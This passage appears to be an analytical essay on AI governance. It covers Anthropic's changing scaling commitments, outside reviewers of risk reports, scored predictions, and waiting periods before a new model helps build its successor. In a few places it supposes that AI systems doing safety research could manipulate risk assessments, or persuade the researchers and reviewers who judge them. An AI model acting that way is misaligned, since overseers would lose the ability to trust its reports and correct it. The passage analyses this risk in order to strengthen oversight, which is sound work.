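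By Anthropic's own account, when it wrote its 2023 policy it recognised that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. It has since learned that this hope was too optimistic, but it could have made the original promise conditional on that help. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* instead allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This promise is weaker, but people could see the exception before they relied on it.

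Under the current version, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. The company would be judging its own lead when it had the most to lose from a delay.

If Anthropic had changed its rules only because of what it learned, nobody could have predicted which way the changes would go. Someone who predicted in 2023 that the most demanding promises would weaken when Anthropic had to act on them would have been right about the pause but wrong about most of the ASL-3 safeguards. The later changes are also mixed, since the trust gained powers in April. These cases are too few to establish a general tendency, but they are enough that the researcher shouldn't assume a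 demanding promise will survive until she needs it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The company's policy allows this classification because an expected doubling in the pace of progress counts as well as an observed one. Anthropic let its expected future view make its present classification more cautious. If that view turns out to be wrong, Anthropic will have taken some unnecessary precautions, whereas acting early on expected confidence in claim A could lead to a handover that nobody can reverse.

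### Reviewers and recorded predictions

Anthropic's policy also bars outside reviewers of its risk reports, both organisations and individuals, from having a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see almost everything, have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements. METR could criticise the August report but had no power to stop anything. The policy requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Even then, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is good enough.

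Reviewers also need evidence that is free of the system's influence. Anthropic warns in the policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results. Suppose that in the earlier example, whatever misleads the researcher also misleads the reviewers, and they confirm 60% of misaligned systems instead of 10%. If the chance of persuasion is 0.2, the rule is then worth −0.3 instead of 1.8.

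Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can look for evidence that a written report leaves out. But they may also get used to the systems and come to like the staff, so a laboratory should replace its embedded evaluators regularly and keep some reviewers outside.

Recording predictions takes much less work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways past the company's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company set a deadline of January 2027, specified the comparison it would make and reported "moderate confidence" of success. It recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. Anyone can see that it met its deadline, but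 "moderate confidence" is too vague to score, and Anthropic graded the result itself.

A prediction about what would change the researcher's mind should include numbers. She might write that there is a 35% chance that outsiders will learn to pick out misaligned models from their internal activity alone. If they do, her credence in A should rise to 0.7, and if they don't, it should fall to about 0.24. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her current credence of 0.4, so the plan is coherent. If her credence is 0.95 in two years and the outsiders have failed, she will know that something she hadn't planned for has changed her mind. It may be good evidence, but she will have to say what it is.

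Amodei writes in his essay that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind. If habit or money keeps its leaders confident regardless of the evidence, the promise will never take effect.

### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure and reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time.

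Critics think this is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use an existing model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the proposals as a step forward but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement.

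What people do during the wait also matters to the researcher. Fourteen days is less than half the time Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report, so a new model could be helping to build its successor before anyone outside had finished assessing it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a review and some response to it. The commitment Häggström quotes covers only research to improve the capabilities of future models, so Anthropic could still use the new model for alignment research, including the research behind its own safety assessment.

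A waiting period designed to protect people's judgement would keep the new system out of that assessment. It could also give them time to cool off, since the effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly fades. If the researcher stopped talking to the system, the wait would help her recover from a recent persuasive conversation, but it would do much less to counter the effect of two years of growing used to AI systems.

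Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. This is better than ending the delay on a fixed date regardless of the findings, but the decision still depends on how satisfied the company feels in January. A laboratory that doubts its later judgement could instead specify, before the delay begins, which results would end it, and let someone else decide whether it has achieved them.
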